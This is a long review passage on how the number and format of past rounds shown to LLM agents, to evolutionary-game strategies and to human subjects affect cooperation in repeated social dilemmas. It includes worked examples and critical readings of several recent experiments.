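Other researchers have tested the form of the record rather than its length. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) has four models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same past presented in different formats, and identifies which pairs of formats differ significantly in payoff and cooperation rate. The paper argues that a result that depends on a choice like this can't support a general claim until someone has checked the alternatives.

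*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a suitable set-up for such checks, with 30 ten-round games per condition. Four models (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5) each play four fixed programs (tit-for-tat, random, always cooperate and always defect) and an agent with a matching configuration. The fixed programs are the better test because, when both players get a new memory format, its effect on one agent is mixed up with the other's reaction. The program that runs the games counts an answer as a defection if it still can't read it after one retry. This rule should be checked separately, since a memory format that produced more garbled answers would look less cooperative for that reason alone.

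The memory view explains why the same model can look forgiving in one experiment and unforgiving in another. It can't explain why models with identical records play differently, as they did in all but one column of the first table. GPT-4o also hardly reacted to the second round. Its largest change in any of the 16 situations was from 50 cooperative answers to 43.

### The joint view

If one more round of memory changes Claude a lot and GPT-4o hardly at all, the effect of memory depends on the model. The counts in Pal and colleagues can be used to work out the effect for a case they didn't run, in which two copies of the same model have been cooperating and one defects by mistake. If each copy then cooperates with the frequency measured for its situation, we can calculate how long it takes until both cooperate in the same round again.

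| Model | One round in view | Two rounds in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.2 rounds on average | 5.7 rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 rounds | 1.2 rounds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 rounds | Never, both keep defecting |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never, each cooperates in half the rounds | Never, each cooperates in a quarter of the rounds |
| GPT-4o | Never, both keep defecting | Never, both keep defecting |

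Claude's row is the easiest to follow by hand. With one round in view, the wronged copy defects and the copy that slipped goes back to cooperating. The two then take turns defecting, like two tit-for-tat players, and average 2.5 points a round. With two rounds in view, the copy that slipped sees that its defection was unprovoked and defects again, so both defect. The pair then repeats a four-round cycle in which both defect, one cooperates alone, both defect, and the other cooperates alone, for an average of 1.75 points a round.

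The same extra round makes Llama recover faster, GPT-5 and Gemini recover more slowly or not at all, and Claude settle at a lower level. It doesn't change GPT-4o's behavior. The figures are rough. A model that gave no cooperative answers out of 50 could still have a true cooperation rate of up to 7%, so "never" here means "not for a long time". The direction of the changes is fairly clear, though, and differs between models.

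Tewolde and colleagues compared ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate, but their design is also the broadest test of the joint view. They used six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning) and collected more than 50,000 decisions across the four games described earlier. When the games last a single round, agents almost always defect. The researchers then varied what past play the agents saw and whether the partner stayed the same. The score runs from 0, what everyone gets if all defect, to 1, what everyone gets if all cooperate. With the payoffs they chose, the average score in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game equals the average cooperation rate.

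| Condition | Past play in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One round only | None | 0.07 |
| Same partner throughout | The last three rounds together | 0.59 |
| New partner every round | The last three rounds of the agent and of its partner | 0.32 |
| New partner every round, longer trail | The same, plus what earlier opponents had done before those matches | 0.23 |

This ordering is hard to predict from theory. With enough rounds ahead and enough visible history, full cooperation is an equilibrium in every condition except the first. Among the agents that had any information, those in the last row had the most and cooperated least, although the gap between the last two rows is within the margins of error of about 0.1.

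The two conditions differ in their prompts as well as in whether the partner changes. With a fixed partner, the prompt lists the last three rounds, newest first, with one line per player giving the move under a neutral label (A0 or A1) and no points. With changing partners, it gives moves and points for the agent's own recent matches, then the same for the new partner. The longer version adds a nested list under each match, showing what that opponent had done before and what that opponent's opponents had done. The models did worse with these nested histories, which are hard to follow, and the format may have contributed. Tewolde and colleagues also suggest this possibility. A clean comparison would show the fixed-partner history in the nested layout too.

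Having any record could reduce the cooperation a partner received. In the conditions with changing partners, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no history yet.

The score also depends on the game. With the same models, the same three-round window and the same partner throughout, it was 0.89 in the trust game, 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.36 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.33 in the public goods game. The trust game scored highest even though it needs the highest continuation probability for punishment to work.

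The mix of partners also affects the results. The experimenters simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, a method known as replicator dynamics. With a fixed partner, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. The models and their memory stayed the same, and only how often each model met the others changed. If the joint view of cooperation rates is right, it probably has to include the game and the partners as well as the model and its memory.

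Some evidence also supports the disposition view. Tewolde and colleagues tested windows of two, three and four rounds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found cooperation rates of 85%, 77% and 85%. They conclude that the window hardly matters when the partner stays the same. With changing partners and the longer trail, the rates were 54%, 36% and 41%, which they took as a sign that shorter windows help. Two to four rounds is a narrow range, and each pairing of models played only three times, so we can't infer much from either conclusion about an agent that sees 80 rounds.

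### Where the views part

The three views predict different results for the same experiments, which makes it possible to test them.

| Question | Disposition view | Memory view | Joint view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does changing only the memory change cooperation? | Slightly | Yes, in much the same way for every model | Yes, in different ways for different models |
| Does the length of the record matter, or its content? | Neither matters much | Either could, whatever the model | It depends on how a given model reacts to a given entry |
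| Does a compressed memory distort play? | Not if the summary is accurate | Yes, whenever it drops or adds something | Yes, and how depends on which model writes it and which one reads it |
| Do rankings of models survive a change of memory? | Yes | There is little left to rank once the memory is the same | Often not |

Changing only the memory is difficult. The prompt that Liu and colleagues use includes the number of recent rounds the agent can see, so a longer window also changes a sentence of the instructions. That change could affect the results, since a single sentence about stopping probabilities was enough to turn Llama from generous to grim.

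The two-round questions partly separate the effects of length and content. When the last round was mutual cooperation, Claude cooperated 50 times out of 50 after three of the four possible earlier rounds, but never when its partner had exploited it in the earlier round. All 16 histories are the same length, so content must matter, at least in short records. Length could still matter in a record of hundreds of rounds, for instance if the model stops reading it carefully.

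The split between the model f and the memory m is harder to maintain when the agent's own model compresses its history into summaries or reflections, because f then also shapes m. Suppose a model tends to describe a partner who defected once as untrustworthy, and then defects because its notes call the partner untrustworthy. On the disposition view, both the description and the defection reflect the model's character. On the memory view, the defection is an artefact of the notes, because the same model might have gone back to cooperating if the program had shown it the plain log. Both views fit the behaviour, and only an experiment that varies the model writing the notes separately from the model reading them could distinguish between the two.

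The question about rankings is probably the most practical of the four, since people choose models by them. In the calculation with one mistaken defection, GPT-4o comes last or ties for last with either memory, but Gemini recovers with one round in view and ends up in permanent defection with two, so it drops from above Claude to below it. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most of the six models when the partner stayed the same and the least when partners changed, while Qwen3-30B went from fifth to first. Even with the partner fixed, Qwen was last in the prisoner's dilemma with a three-round window and second with a four-round one. These scores are points earned, so a low one can mean that a model was exploited rather than uncooperative. Most of the gaps are also about as large as the margins of error, so some ranks would change by chance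 even if the memory stayed the same. A fair test of whether rankings hold when the memory changes therefore has to rerun the same memory design as well as switch to a new one.

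## What theory and human experiments say about longer memory

A longer record of a partner can make an agent more or less forgiving, depending on how the agent uses it. Published theoretical models support both outcomes, and a small worked example explains much of the disagreement.

### Two rules for the same record

Agent A follows the rule from the earlier example of the forgiver and the grudge-holder. It defects if it can see any defection by its partner, and otherwise cooperates. Agent B cooperates if its partner cooperated in at least half of the rounds it can see, and otherwise defects. Both play against a partner that defects in the first five rounds and then always cooperates. An agent's time to forgive is the number of rounds it keeps defecting after the partner starts cooperating.

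With a two-round memory, both agents see two defections in round 6 and defect. In round 7 they see one defection and one cooperative move, and B cooperates. A defects once more and cooperates only from round 8, so it takes two rounds to forgive, while B takes one.

With a ten-round window, the defection from round 5 stays in A's prompt through round 15, so A takes ten rounds to cooperate again. B still sees the whole game in round 11, when its partner has cooperated in five of the ten visible rounds, so B cooperates again after five rounds. With an unlimited window, A never cooperates again, while B still takes five rounds.

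Suppose instead that the partner cooperates for 100 rounds and then defects once by mistake. If the window is two rounds or longer, B ignores the mistake, because at least half of the visible rounds are still cooperative. A defects until the mistake leaves the window.

| Rounds in view | A, after five opening defections | B, after five opening defections | A, after one slip | B, after one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
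| 2 | 2 rounds | 1 round | 2 rounds | At once |
| 10 | 10 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | At once |
| Unlimited | Never | 5 rounds | Never | At once |

Agent A forgives a defection only after it drops out of the agent's memory window. Agent B forgives because of its rule, and extending its window beyond ten rounds doesn't change its behavior in either case.

Forgetting can also make an agent harsher. If the partner cooperates for 100 rounds and then defects in every round, B keeps cooperating until defections make up more than half of the rounds it sees. That takes 2 rounds with a window of two, 6 rounds with a window of ten, and 101 rounds with an unlimited window. A longer window therefore makes B more trusting and easier to exploit, whereas it makes A less forgiving.

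A partner can exploit B's tolerance even when the window is short. If the partner alternates between cooperating and defecting, its record is always at least half cooperative with any of these three windows, so B never punishes it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that partner averages 4 points a round, compared with 3 if it always cooperated.

A does poorly against agents like itself. After one mistake, two copies of A end up defecting permanently, as two grim-trigger players do, even if they see only the last two rounds. Each copy sees the other's punishment as a new defection, so new defections enter its window before the old ones leave.

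### Models in which longer memory helps

Theorists mostly study these questions with evolutionary models. A computer simulates a population whose members play a repeated game and copy strategies that earn more than their own. Occasionally, a member tries a new strategy at random. Researchers see which strategies last and how much the population cooperates, and they can repeat the simulation for players with longer memories.

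Hauert and Schuster (1997), in *Effects of increasing the number of players and memory size*, simulated an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players choose with some randomness, varying the payoffs, the number of players and the length of memory. Win-stay, lose-shift, already a strong strategy for two players with one round of memory, remained outstanding when players had longer memories or more opponents.

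Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, explain why a strategy of this kind does well. They require a good strategy to keep cooperating after both players have cooperated, to return to cooperation within k rounds when two copies of it meet and one makes a mistake, and to punish a lone defection for at least k rounds. They prove that only one family of strategies, which they call all-or-none, meets all three requirements. An all-or-none player cooperates if, in each of the last k rounds, both players made the same move, whether that was to cooperate or to defect. With k = 1 this is win-stay, lose-shift.

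If one of two such players with k = 2 defects by mistake, their moves differ in that round. Both then defect for the next two rounds, because the last two rounds still include the mismatch. After that, the last two rounds are both mutual defections, so the moves match and both players cooperate again. Two copies of agent A would keep defecting forever in the same situation, because A counts every defection by its partner as an offence, even one that was a punishment, while the all-or-none player also takes its own move into account.

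The gain from longer memory is easiest to see in the donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means paying a cost c so that the partner receives a larger benefit b. Mutual cooperation earns each player b − c and mutual defection earns nothing. A player who defects once saves c, and then loses b − c in each of k punished rounds. Defecting doesn't pay if k(b − c) ≥ c, or

b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k.

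With one round of memory, the benefit must be at least twice the cost. With two rounds it must be at least 1.5 times the cost, and with three rounds at least 1.33 times.

Hilbe and colleagues also checked all 65,536 strategies that use two rounds of memory and never choose at random, with a 1% chance of error in each move. Eleven were both stable and fully cooperative apart from errors. Four of these behave as all-or-none over two rounds, four behave as all-or-none over one round, and the other three are versions of the one-round strategy that punish a round late. The two-round strategies are stable at lower benefits, but they cooperate slightly less with themselves (95% of the time, against 97%) because each error leads to two rounds of defection instead of one. So longer memory helps when the benefit of cooperation is low, but one round is enough when the benefit is high.

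The most common version of the game has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are exactly at the limit for one round of memory. This theory therefore suggests that a second round should make cooperation safer in that version, but it gives little reason to think that a tenth would add much.

### What players lose when they only count

Agent B counts cooperative rounds and ignores their order. Hilbe and colleagues simulated players with the same limitation, who remembered how often each side had cooperated in up to three rounds but not when. Longer memory did not substantially increase cooperation among these players. Hilbe and colleagues explain that players use the timing of past moves to coordinate with each other again, and totals leave out that timing.

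*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies players who respond only to their partner's last n moves. In the donation game, a strategy that counts the defections in those moves can sustain full cooperation if it always cooperates when there are none, and if its probability of cooperating falls by at least c/(nb) for each one. Here c is what a player gives up by cooperating and b is what the partner gains.

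If the benefit is twice the cost, a player who sees the last two rounds may cooperate at most 75% of the time after seeing one defection. With ten rounds in view, the limit is 95%. The longer window allows a milder reaction, but the reaction lasts longer. A defection stays in view for n rounds, and the partner's expected loss in each round is c/(nb) × b = c/n. The total loss is therefore c, which equals what the partner saved by defecting.

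Agent A passes this test at any window length, since it stops cooperating altogether at the first defection. Agent B fails with any window of two or more, because it doesn't react to a single defection. But A does badly in a game with occasional mistakes, because one mistaken defection is enough to make it stop cooperating. A strategy that reduces its cooperation by just the required amount lies between the two, and is a version of generous tit-for-tat with a longer memory.

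Glynatsi and colleagues then simulated evolution with one, two and three rounds of memory. Longer memory clearly raised cooperation when players could react to the order of moves, but had much less effect when they only counted how many were cooperative. The strategies that evolved also tended to punish a defection in the last round more than one from the round before, although the mathematical condition treats the two alike.

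### Small groups and large groups

Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, studied an infinitely repeated public goods game in which players remember only how many times they and their opponents cooperated in the last m rounds. They calculated how likely a random strategy is to be robust, meaning that no newcomer strategy that produces a different kind of outcome can displace it by earning more. They did this separately for strategies that sustain full cooperation and for strategies that sustain full defection.

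In two-player games, longer memory made robust cooperative strategies more common relative to robust defecting ones, so populations spent more of their time cooperating. It did not make any single strategy better. A long memory helps a population of cooperators catch and punish a rare defector, which greatly lowers the defector's payoff. It also helps a population of defectors punish a rare cooperator, but this changes little because they would have defected anyway.

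In a larger group the effect mostly disappears. Stewart and Plotkin simulated a population of ten in which a cooperator gives up 1 point to produce 1.2 points, which the group shares equally. A cooperator gets back 0.6 points in a two-player game but only 0.12 in a ten-player game, so the gain from defecting rises from 0.4 to 0.88. Each player's punishment also has less effect on any one defector in the larger game. When memory length could evolve too, it rose quickly in the two-player game and cooperators took over from defectors. In the ten-player game, memory had reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common.

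In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) matched players using simple strategies with players using more complex ones that require more memory. The simpler players often did better than their opponents, but everyone did best when all players used the complex strategies. The paper describes the choice of how much memory to use as a social dilemma in its own right.

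Besides remembering what a partner did, players use memory to judge how well a strategy has worked. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, players with perfect memory of their payoffs reach higher cooperation rates than players with limited memory, most clearly when the benefit of cooperation is high.

### A model in which shorter memory helps

Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel (2012), in *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, found instead that longer memory helps cooperation only up to a point. In their model, agents on a network play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent learns about others from its own games and from its neighbours' experience, so it may know how a partner it has not met behaved in the past. It can use only the last h interactions. If h is very small, cooperation doesn't emerge in the long run. Societies can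 become largely cooperative when h is around 5 to 10, and increasing h further reduces cooperation.

An earlier version of *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* models how altruists, defectors and conditional cooperators become more or less common through evolution. No single feature of the model (local interaction, direct and second-hand reputation, limited memory) was enough to produce cooperation.

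| Model | Who plays | What a player remembers | What evolution can change | Effect of longer memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues | Pairs or larger groups | Every move in the last n rounds | The whole strategy | Helps when cooperation pays little |
| Stewart and Plotkin | Pairs or larger groups | Each side's total of cooperative moves in the last m rounds | The whole strategy, and in some runs the memory length | Helps in small groups |
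| Horváth and colleagues | Neighbours on a network | The last h interactions, with second-hand information | How common each of three types is | Helps up to about 5–10, then harms |

The factor in the fourth column probably accounts for much of the difference. In the first two models, strategies that make poor use of a long record lose out to strategies that make good use of it. A player with a long memory can also ignore most of it, so remembering more rounds only adds to the available strategies. In the network model, evolution cannot change how conditional cooperators judge others. If their way of judging works badly with a long record, evolution can only replace them with altruists or defectors.

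*How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) reports that long memory harms cooperation in the network model through a "punishment trap", in which accumulated records of defection lock agents into retaliating against each other. Two copies of agent A fall into the same trap after a single mistake. Second-hand information should make the trap easier to fall into, since one defection can then appear in several neighbours' records.

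Hishiki and colleagues also list studies in which the effect changes direction depending on the temptation to defect, the type of game or the structure of the population, and they say that no unified explanation has emerged. The two-rule example suggests there may not be one, at least not in terms of memory length alone.

### An experiment with 368 students

Memory length is hard to study in the laboratory because people can't choose to forget. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, got around this by hiding who was playing whom. They put 368 students at Beijing Normal University into groups of eight. Each student played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a random partner from the group in every round. Before each choice, the screen showed what the student and the current partner had done in their last L meetings, where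 L was 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the condition. The students knew nothing else about their partners.

The payoffs were 3 for a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. This is equivalent to a donation game in which the benefit is exactly twice the cost. Hilbe and colleagues calculate that at this ratio one round of memory is just enough to sustain cooperation, and further rounds should do no harm.

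Cooperation started near 50% in every condition and fell at first. When the screen showed no past meetings, it kept falling, to about 10%. When the screen showed one to four, it recovered and eventually passed 50%. Over the last 70 rounds analyzed, cooperation was highest with two past meetings shown, at about 60%.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a memory of two rounds is best for cooperation. Their tests support a weaker claim, because they report a significant advantage for two rounds over none and over four, but not over one or three, and each condition had only about nine groups. Cooperation clearly jumps when people go from no memory to a little. The evidence is reasonably good that four rounds are worse than two, but it doesn't establish exactly where cooperation peaks.

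Individually, between 70% and 80% of the students mostly followed something very like rule B. They cooperated with partners who had cooperated in more than half of the visible meetings and defected against those who had cooperated in fewer than half. When the record was split evenly, either move fitted this category. But an extra defection in a partner's record reduced their cooperation more than an extra cooperative move raised it, so they also behaved a little like agent A.

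Longer memory had two opposite effects on these students. When the visible record was spotless, they were less likely to defect anyway if the record was longer. When the record contained defections, a longer one did more damage. Ma and colleagues express this in a formula for the probability that a conditional cooperator cooperates, where n is the number of cooperative moves by the partner among the last L:

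(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L), with α = 0.097 and σ = 0.30.

For a fully cooperative record, the first factor is 1 and the formula gives 70%, 91%, 97% and 99% as L goes from 1 to 4, with almost all of the gain coming by the second or third meeting. For a half-cooperative record, it gives 80% with two meetings in view and 76% with four. The formula reproduces the peak at two, but this is a weak test because Ma and colleagues chose its two constants to fit four cooperation rates.

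The clearest sign that forgetting can work like forgiveness in people comes from pairs whose visible history was all defection. Among these pairs, students who saw only one past meeting went back to cooperating significantly more often than students who saw two, three or four. A longer record could make the defection look like a pattern of betrayal rather than one bad round.

Most pairs settled into steady cooperation or steady defection and rarely left either state. A cooperation rate of 60% in this experiment therefore reflects a mix of cooperating and defecting pairs more than a typical student who cooperates 60% of the time.

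Ma and colleagues also suggest that natural selection may have kept human working memory small because a small memory helps people cooperate. They offer this only as a possible explanation, and the difference between two and four meetings in one experiment is weak evidence for it.

### From fixed rules to a language model

The students' screen closely resembles a history window in a language-model agent's prompt, because in both cases the experimenter decides how many past rounds are visible and shows them accurately. This makes the study by Ma and colleagues a better guide to experiments with language models than most of the theory. The researchers changed the record the players saw and left the players as they were, whereas in the evolutionary models the strategies adapt to the memory over millions of trials.

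Students with no history on the screen cooperated less and less over the game, so they must have been learning from their general experience of the group. A language-model agent with no history in its prompt can't do that, so the two conditions don't match exactly.

The larger difference is in how the record leads to a choice. In the theory, a strategy is a fixed table or formula. Agent A keeps the same strategy when its window grows from 2 rounds to 10, so we could calculate the effect of the window by itself. Hishiki and colleagues point out that nobody specifies this step for a language model. The model reads the record as text and infers what it means for the next move, so the same history could support cooperation in one model and undermine it in another. In their simulations with Gemini 2.0 Flash, cooperation fell as the history grew, and it fell much further when the prompt also gave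 each agent a set of personality scores.

A language model may also follow one rule with a short record and another with a long one, as Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do in the two-round tests by Pal and colleagues. So if cooperation falls when researchers lengthen a model's window, the model may still be reacting to old defections, as agent A does, or it may have switched to a different rule.

The evolutionary results are therefore best taken as claims about what is possible. Hilbe and colleagues show that an agent with two rounds of memory can sustain cooperation in games where an agent with one round can't. The proof doesn't imply that a given language model will use the second round this way, since the experiments with language models have no process that removes models that use it badly.

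To see which rule an agent resembles, researchers could test it at several window lengths against a scripted partner that defects five times and then cooperates. An agent like A takes longer to forgive each time the window grows, and never forgives if the window covers the whole game. An agent like B stops getting slower once the window reaches about twice the number of defections. A single window length isn't enough to distinguish them, because an agent that forgives after ten rounds with ten rounds in view might have forgiven then whatever the window length.

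## Changing the number of past rounds an agent sees

Fontana and colleagues ran a rough version of such a test in 2024, with a scripted partner that defects in every round. They tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all now long out of date. Each game lasted 100 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and they repeated each game 100 times.

When Llama 2's prompt included only the last ten rounds, it settled into defection after five to ten rounds and kept defecting. When the prompt included the whole game, it started the same way but then cooperated more often, and from about round 50 it cooperated every time. Cooperating with this partner earns 0 points a round and defecting earns 1, so Llama 2 scored about 50 points less in the second half of the game with the full history than with the last ten rounds.

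The imaginary agents A and B would both defect against this partner from round 2 on, whatever their window. Llama 2 with the full record behaved differently from both. In the second half of the game, its q, the probability of cooperating after a partner's defection, was close to 1. That would normally count as extreme forgiveness, but this partner never cooperated, so a player that wants points has no reason to cooperate with it.

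Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 leans toward positive ideas such as cooperation, and that it is bad at drawing conclusions from long prompts. Their data partly count against the second explanation. When they asked the models questions about the record, such as which action player A played in round 5, accuracy was 80% to 100% on most questions. So Llama 2 could usually find a move in a long record, but it doesn't seem to have acted on what the record showed.

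Changing the window made little difference to Llama 3, which defected, or to GPT-3.5, which kept cooperating in about a fifth of the rounds. The researchers used a ten-round window for all their other games because defection is the only sensible reply to this partner and a ten-round window produced it. That is a fair way to check that a model can follow the game, but it means that their description of Llama 2 as forgiving toward partners that defect less than 30% of the time applies to the model when it sees ten rounds.

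### Nine window lengths over 500 rounds

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when both players remember more, which experiments with a scripted partner can't show. Copies of the same model played each other, and both copies always saw the same number of past rounds. The seven models were open-weight, ranging from Mistral-7B (2023) to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (2025), and none was among the strongest available when the paper came out. Each model played the four games described earlier with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 past rounds in the prompt. Liu and colleagues ran each combination three times, for 500 rounds each time.

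The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in ten of the 28 pairings of a model with a game.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 81.7 | 100 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
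| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
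| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 61.9 | 8.0 |

Averaging over the seven models makes the overall shape easier to see:

| Game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43 | 100 | 98 | 90 | 87 | 87 |
| Public goods | 14 | 73 | 78 | 70 | 58 | 51 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 31 | 63 | 74 | 60 | 60 | 39 |
| Trust game | 4 | 51 | 58 | 52 | 33 | 23 |
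| All four | 23 | 72 | 77 | 68 | 60 | 50 |

Showing agents one past round instead of none raises average cooperation by 49 points, while increasing the number from 2 to 80 lowers it by 27. The gain from the first round matches theory, but the condition with no history is also a little odd, because the prompt tells the agent that the other player will see its action in future rounds even though neither player sees any past rounds.

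The window matters least in the prisoner's dilemma, the game most other studies use. Five of the seven models cooperated in at least 99.9% of choices at every window from 1 to 80 rounds, and most of the drop in the average comes from GPT-OSS-20B. In the trust game, five of the seven ended below 10% cooperation. A study that tested these models only on the prisoner's dilemma would probably have concluded that longer memory is harmless.

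Increasing the number of visible rounds from one to two can affect cooperation as much as increasing it from 2 to 80. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B never cooperated with one round visible but cooperated 74% of the time with two. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation fell from 100% to 50.8%. In half of the 28 pairings, agents that saw one round cooperated either always or never. You would expect this from a model that reacts to the last round in a fixed way, because once all players make the same move, and each copy responds by repeating it, play stays the same for the rest of the game.

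### How the decline develops during a game

The prompt gives a 99% chance of another round, but the program apparently didn't apply this rule, because all the runs lasted 500 rounds. If each round had a 1% chance of being the last, fewer than one game in a hundred would last that long. The 500 rounds give the long windows time to fill. Until round 41, agents with windows of 40 and 80 both see the whole game so far, and their prompts differ only in the sentence that gives the window length.

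The points show that most of the harm from a long window develops as the game goes on. Liu and colleagues report two averages for each condition, a plain one over all 500 rounds and a discounted one that gives the first 100 rounds almost two thirds of the weight. In the trust game, mutual cooperation earns 10 points and mutual defection earns 4. With two rounds in view, Gemma-3-12B earned 8.8 points by the discounted average and 8.6 by the plain one, so it did about equally well early and late. With 80 rounds in view, it earned 6.3 and 5.2, so it did better early than late. The same was true at 80 rounds for GPT-OSS-120B (6.0 and 4.8) and Llama-3.3-70B (5.7 and 4.7).

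Most earlier experiments were too short to detect this. Akata and colleagues, for example, used ten-round games, in which extending the window beyond nine rounds would have had no effect.

### Do 18 of 28 pairings decline?

Liu and colleagues report that longer history degrades cooperation in 18 of the 28 pairings. They classify a pairing as "memory immune" if its cooperation rate stays at 95% or above at every window length, and as "memory cursed" otherwise, so a pairing can count as cursed even if its cooperation doesn't decline as the window grows.

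Applied literally, the rule leaves only one immune pairing, Llama-3.3-70B in the traveler's dilemma, because no other pairing reaches 95% with no history. The researchers must have left out the shortest windows. If only windows of two or more rounds count, nine pairings pass, one fewer than the paper's ten. The tenth, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, falls to 90.2% with a ten-round window. It is back at 98.3% with 80 rounds, so calling it immune is reasonable, but it doesn't meet the stated rule.

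A more direct check compares cooperation at 2 rounds with cooperation at 80. Cooperation is lower at 80 in all 18 "cursed" pairings, and in 15 of them it drops by more than 20 percentage points. The other three all involve Mistral-7B, whose cooperation falls by 12 points in the prisoner's dilemma, 9 in the traveler's dilemma and 3 in the trust game. In the trust game, its rate stays between 35% and 40% at every window from 2 to 80 and is highest at 5. The rule counts this pairing as cursed because its rate never comes near 95%, but the model is uncooperative throughout. Excluding this pairing leaves 17 that decline, which hardly changes the main result.

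The paper describes the decline in cooperation as monotonic, but cooperation falls at every step from 2 rounds to 80 in only 6 of the 18 pairings. It also says cooperation most often peaks at two rounds, but in the full table 9 of the 18 pairings peak at one round and only 4 at two. The paper's graphs start at two rounds, so they don't show the one-round peaks.

With three runs per condition, some of the numbers are also very noisy. GPT-OSS-120B in the traveler's dilemma cooperated 100% of the time when it saw 10 past rounds, 66.6% with 20 and 34.2% with 40. The last figure has a standard deviation of 46.6 points, almost exactly what you would get if one run cooperated throughout and the other two hardly at all, in which case no run was close to the average.

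The standard deviations can also be too small. Liu and colleagues report two cooperation rates for the public goods game with GPT-OSS-20B and 80 visible rounds. The main table gives 5.2% ± 0.4, while the figure reported for a later experiment is 21.2% ± 22.3. Variation of this sort doesn't explain drops of 40 or 80 points, but it may explain differences of 10 points between neighbouring windows.

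A falling cooperation rate can also overstate how much the players lost. In the traveler's dilemma, only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. Qwen's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% with 2 rounds in view to 8.0% with 80, one of the largest drops in the study. But its earnings fell only from 4.85 points a round to 3.97, compared with the 2 points each player earns when both claim the minimum. The two copies of Qwen apparently settled on claiming 4 instead of 5. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell similarly, from 92.8% to 12.6%, but its earnings roughly halved, from 4.77 to 2.43.

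### A hundred agents that can walk away

In the games so far, an agent can't leave its partner. Hishiki and colleagues removed this restriction. Their social particle swarm puts 100 agents on a 500-by-500-unit map whose edges wrap around. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with everyone within 50 units. At each of 500 steps, the model reads the agent's situation, then decides where to move and whether to cooperate or defect.

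Two features of the game matter for the results. An agent makes one choice for all its neighbours, so it can't punish a defector without also defecting against the cooperators next to it. Those cooperators' records will then show a defection. The payoffs are 2, 1, −1 and −2, divided by one plus the distance between the players. Two defectors therefore both lose points, and an agent among defectors does better alone.

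The prompt includes the agent's last 0, 1, 2 or 3 interactions with each neighbour. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ten trials per condition, the results were:

| Interactions shown per neighbour | Cooperation rate | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 2.48 |

Agents scattered at random on this map would have about 3.1 neighbours each. Agents with no history formed large, stable groups of cooperators. With one past interaction in view, groups repeatedly formed and collapsed, so the rate of 0.26 is an average over rises and falls. With three, the agents were more spread out than they would be by chance, which means they were avoiding each other.

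Cooperating agents tended to move up and to the right, at about 60 degrees, and defecting agents tended to move left, at 180 degrees, though the game rewards neither direction. If cooperators all drift the same way, they stay together more easily than agents that pick directions at random, so part of the clustering could come from how Gemini picks an angle.

The size of the decline depends heavily on the personalities in the prompts. In the runs in the table, every agent had scores between 0 and 1 for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). With three interactions in view, cooperation was 0.078 with these scores and 0.509 without them. With one interaction in view, an agent's cooperation rate had a correlation of 0.55 with its agreeableness score and −0.23 with its neuroticism score. In one example from the paper, an agent with a neuroticism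 score of 0.8 sees that a neighbour has just defected against it. It explains that it is anxious about being exploited, moves away and defects. An agent that has been told it is anxious could well give more weight to a record of a defection, so the drop to 0.078 may be an effect of memory and personality together.
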